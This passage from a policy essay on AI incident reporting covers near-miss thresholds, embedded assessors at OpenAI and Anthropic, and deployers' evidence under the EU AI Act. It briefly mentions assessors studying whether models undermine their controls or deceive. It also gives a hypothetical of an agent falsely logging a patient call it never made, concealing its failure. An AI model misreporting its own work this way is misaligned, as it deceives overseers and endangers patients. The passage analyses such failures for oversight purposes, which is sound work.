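| A hiring tool gives one good candidate an inexplicably low score, and the recruiter overrides it | No | No | No |
| A loan model rejects far more people from minority districts | Probably, if the scale is large | Possibly, if it runs on such a model | No |
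| A patient dies after an AI system ranks her as non-urgent | Yes, unless the law on medical devices applies instead | Yes, if such a model contributed | No |

The second row is the most troubling because, under Commitment 9, near misses can appear in a report only as background to a serious incident. In the example with 50 deployers, staff might catch all 20 errors every month, and no developer would have to report any of them to an authority.

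*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends setting each threshold according to what the policy is meant to achieve. A high threshold makes sense for reports that an authority must act on within days, and a much lower one for reports that are routinely pooled. For example, a regulator could ask vendors for a quarterly count of caught errors by type and product version, together with the number of uses, which MAUDE lacks. That would be far less work than a full report on each error.

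The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading developers have let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was receiving access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended).

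There is little sign that deployers' reports reach these assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The four areas they will look at are training, tests, use inside OpenAI and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable, which do not include customers' reports. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

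METR's broader access at Anthropic might let it read customers' reports if it asked, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could disclose the redactions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's scheme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

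The assessors have good reason to concentrate on dangers that could affect millions of people, and they may learn little from a report of a false allergy. But other workplace failures could matter a great deal to them. Suppose an AI agent records that it phoned a patient when it never made the call. The clerk who notices will see a false entry in the appointment system, but someone at Apollo Research might see it as a model concealing a failure. At present the clerk's report would probably stop at the software vendor and not reach the assessors, who work at the company that trained the model.

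A developer could fill this gap by giving assessors a random sample of closed reports from vendors and deployers. The assessors could check whether staff had dismissed any reports too quickly, and whether the developer's internal tests would have caught the same failures.

### Giving deployers' evidence more force

Perez compares hospitals and banks that use AI with airlines. An airline has its own engineers and flight data, so it can challenge the manufacturer of its aircraft. Mandatory reports and independent investigators also support the airline. A hospital usually cannot inspect the model behind its tools. Under the EU AI Act, a hospital may have to stop using a system and tell others because of evidence it holds, but it has no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

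Perez proposes three changes to EU law:

- Deployers could see how the developer tested and validated the system.
- They would report serious incidents to the developer and the authority at the same time, instead of telling the developer first.
- Credible evidence from a deployer that a system may need to stop would oblige the authority to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

Access to test records would help a hospital find out whether the vendor had ever tested for false allergies. A small clinic may not have anyone who can interpret the records, so a body acting for many clinics might make better use of them. Vendors will object that the records contain trade secrets. Perez would protect sensitive material but would not let a vendor avoid scrutiny just by calling something sensitive.

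Reporting to the vendor and the authority at the same time takes almost no extra effort and would prevent the vendor from shaping the authority's first impression. The gain is probably small, though, because the deployer must already tell both without delay, and the gain is limited to serious incidents.

Requiring the authority to decide whether a system is dangerous could achieve the most, because the duty would apply even if no one had been hurt. Twelve hospitals could submit a pattern of near misses and receive a decision with reasons. The Act already gives developers a deadline for correcting a dangerous system, but it sets no general deadline for the authority's decision. Much would depend on the meaning of "credible". A random sample with a clear definition of an error should count, and so should matching reports from several sites, whereas one nurse's first report should lead to a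 request for more information. Authorities would also need enough technical staff to make these decisions.

Perez's own data give some support to the idea that authority is missing. Two language models coded 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. When the system could have been stopped and the harm was economic or came from false information, the usual obstacle was that nobody had clear authority to stop it. But the database relies on public sources, so it may miss cases where staff stopped a system before it did harm. The 80% figure therefore probably overstates the share of all AI failures in which nobody stops the system.

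### False alarms, privacy and too many reports

More reports will produce more false alarms. Suppose a vendor tracks 300 types of error, each of which normally produces 10 reports a month, and investigates any type that reaches 20. A given type would reach 20 by chance in about one month in 290, so the vendor should expect roughly one false alarm a month across all 300. That rate is acceptable if an alarm starts an investigation, but far too high if it switches off a tool that hospitals rely on.

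A stop aimed at some users can affect everyone, as happened in June 2026. After officials learned of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company argued that the weakness was narrow and that no one had shown any harm. Full access to the public model returned on 1 July. Perez recommends that emergency orders state their reasons, expire unless renewed and set conditions for restarting the system. He would also require hospitals and banks to maintain a minimum service without AI. His proposals would matter more if evidence from deployers could trigger a stop.

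Pooling also creates a privacy problem, because engineers may need the original recording to reproduce the error. The hospital can keep the recording and at first send only the error type, version and exact false words. If the vendor cannot reproduce the failure, its engineers could examine the recording on the hospital's system.

The number of reports may be the hardest problem for vendors. The 50 deployers in the earlier example produce 100,000 notes a month. If drafts were faulty as often as in the University of California, Davis, pilot and staff reported every faulty draft, the vendor would receive about 32,000 reports a month. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 36 full-time employees. If staff reported only serious errors, it would take about six.

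A vendor could ask for full reports only on serious errors and count the rest. Software can group similar reports, but people should read a sample from each group, because a grouping mistake could hide a rare failure among hundreds of complaints about spelling. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to match incidents to their questions and still found human inspection helpful.
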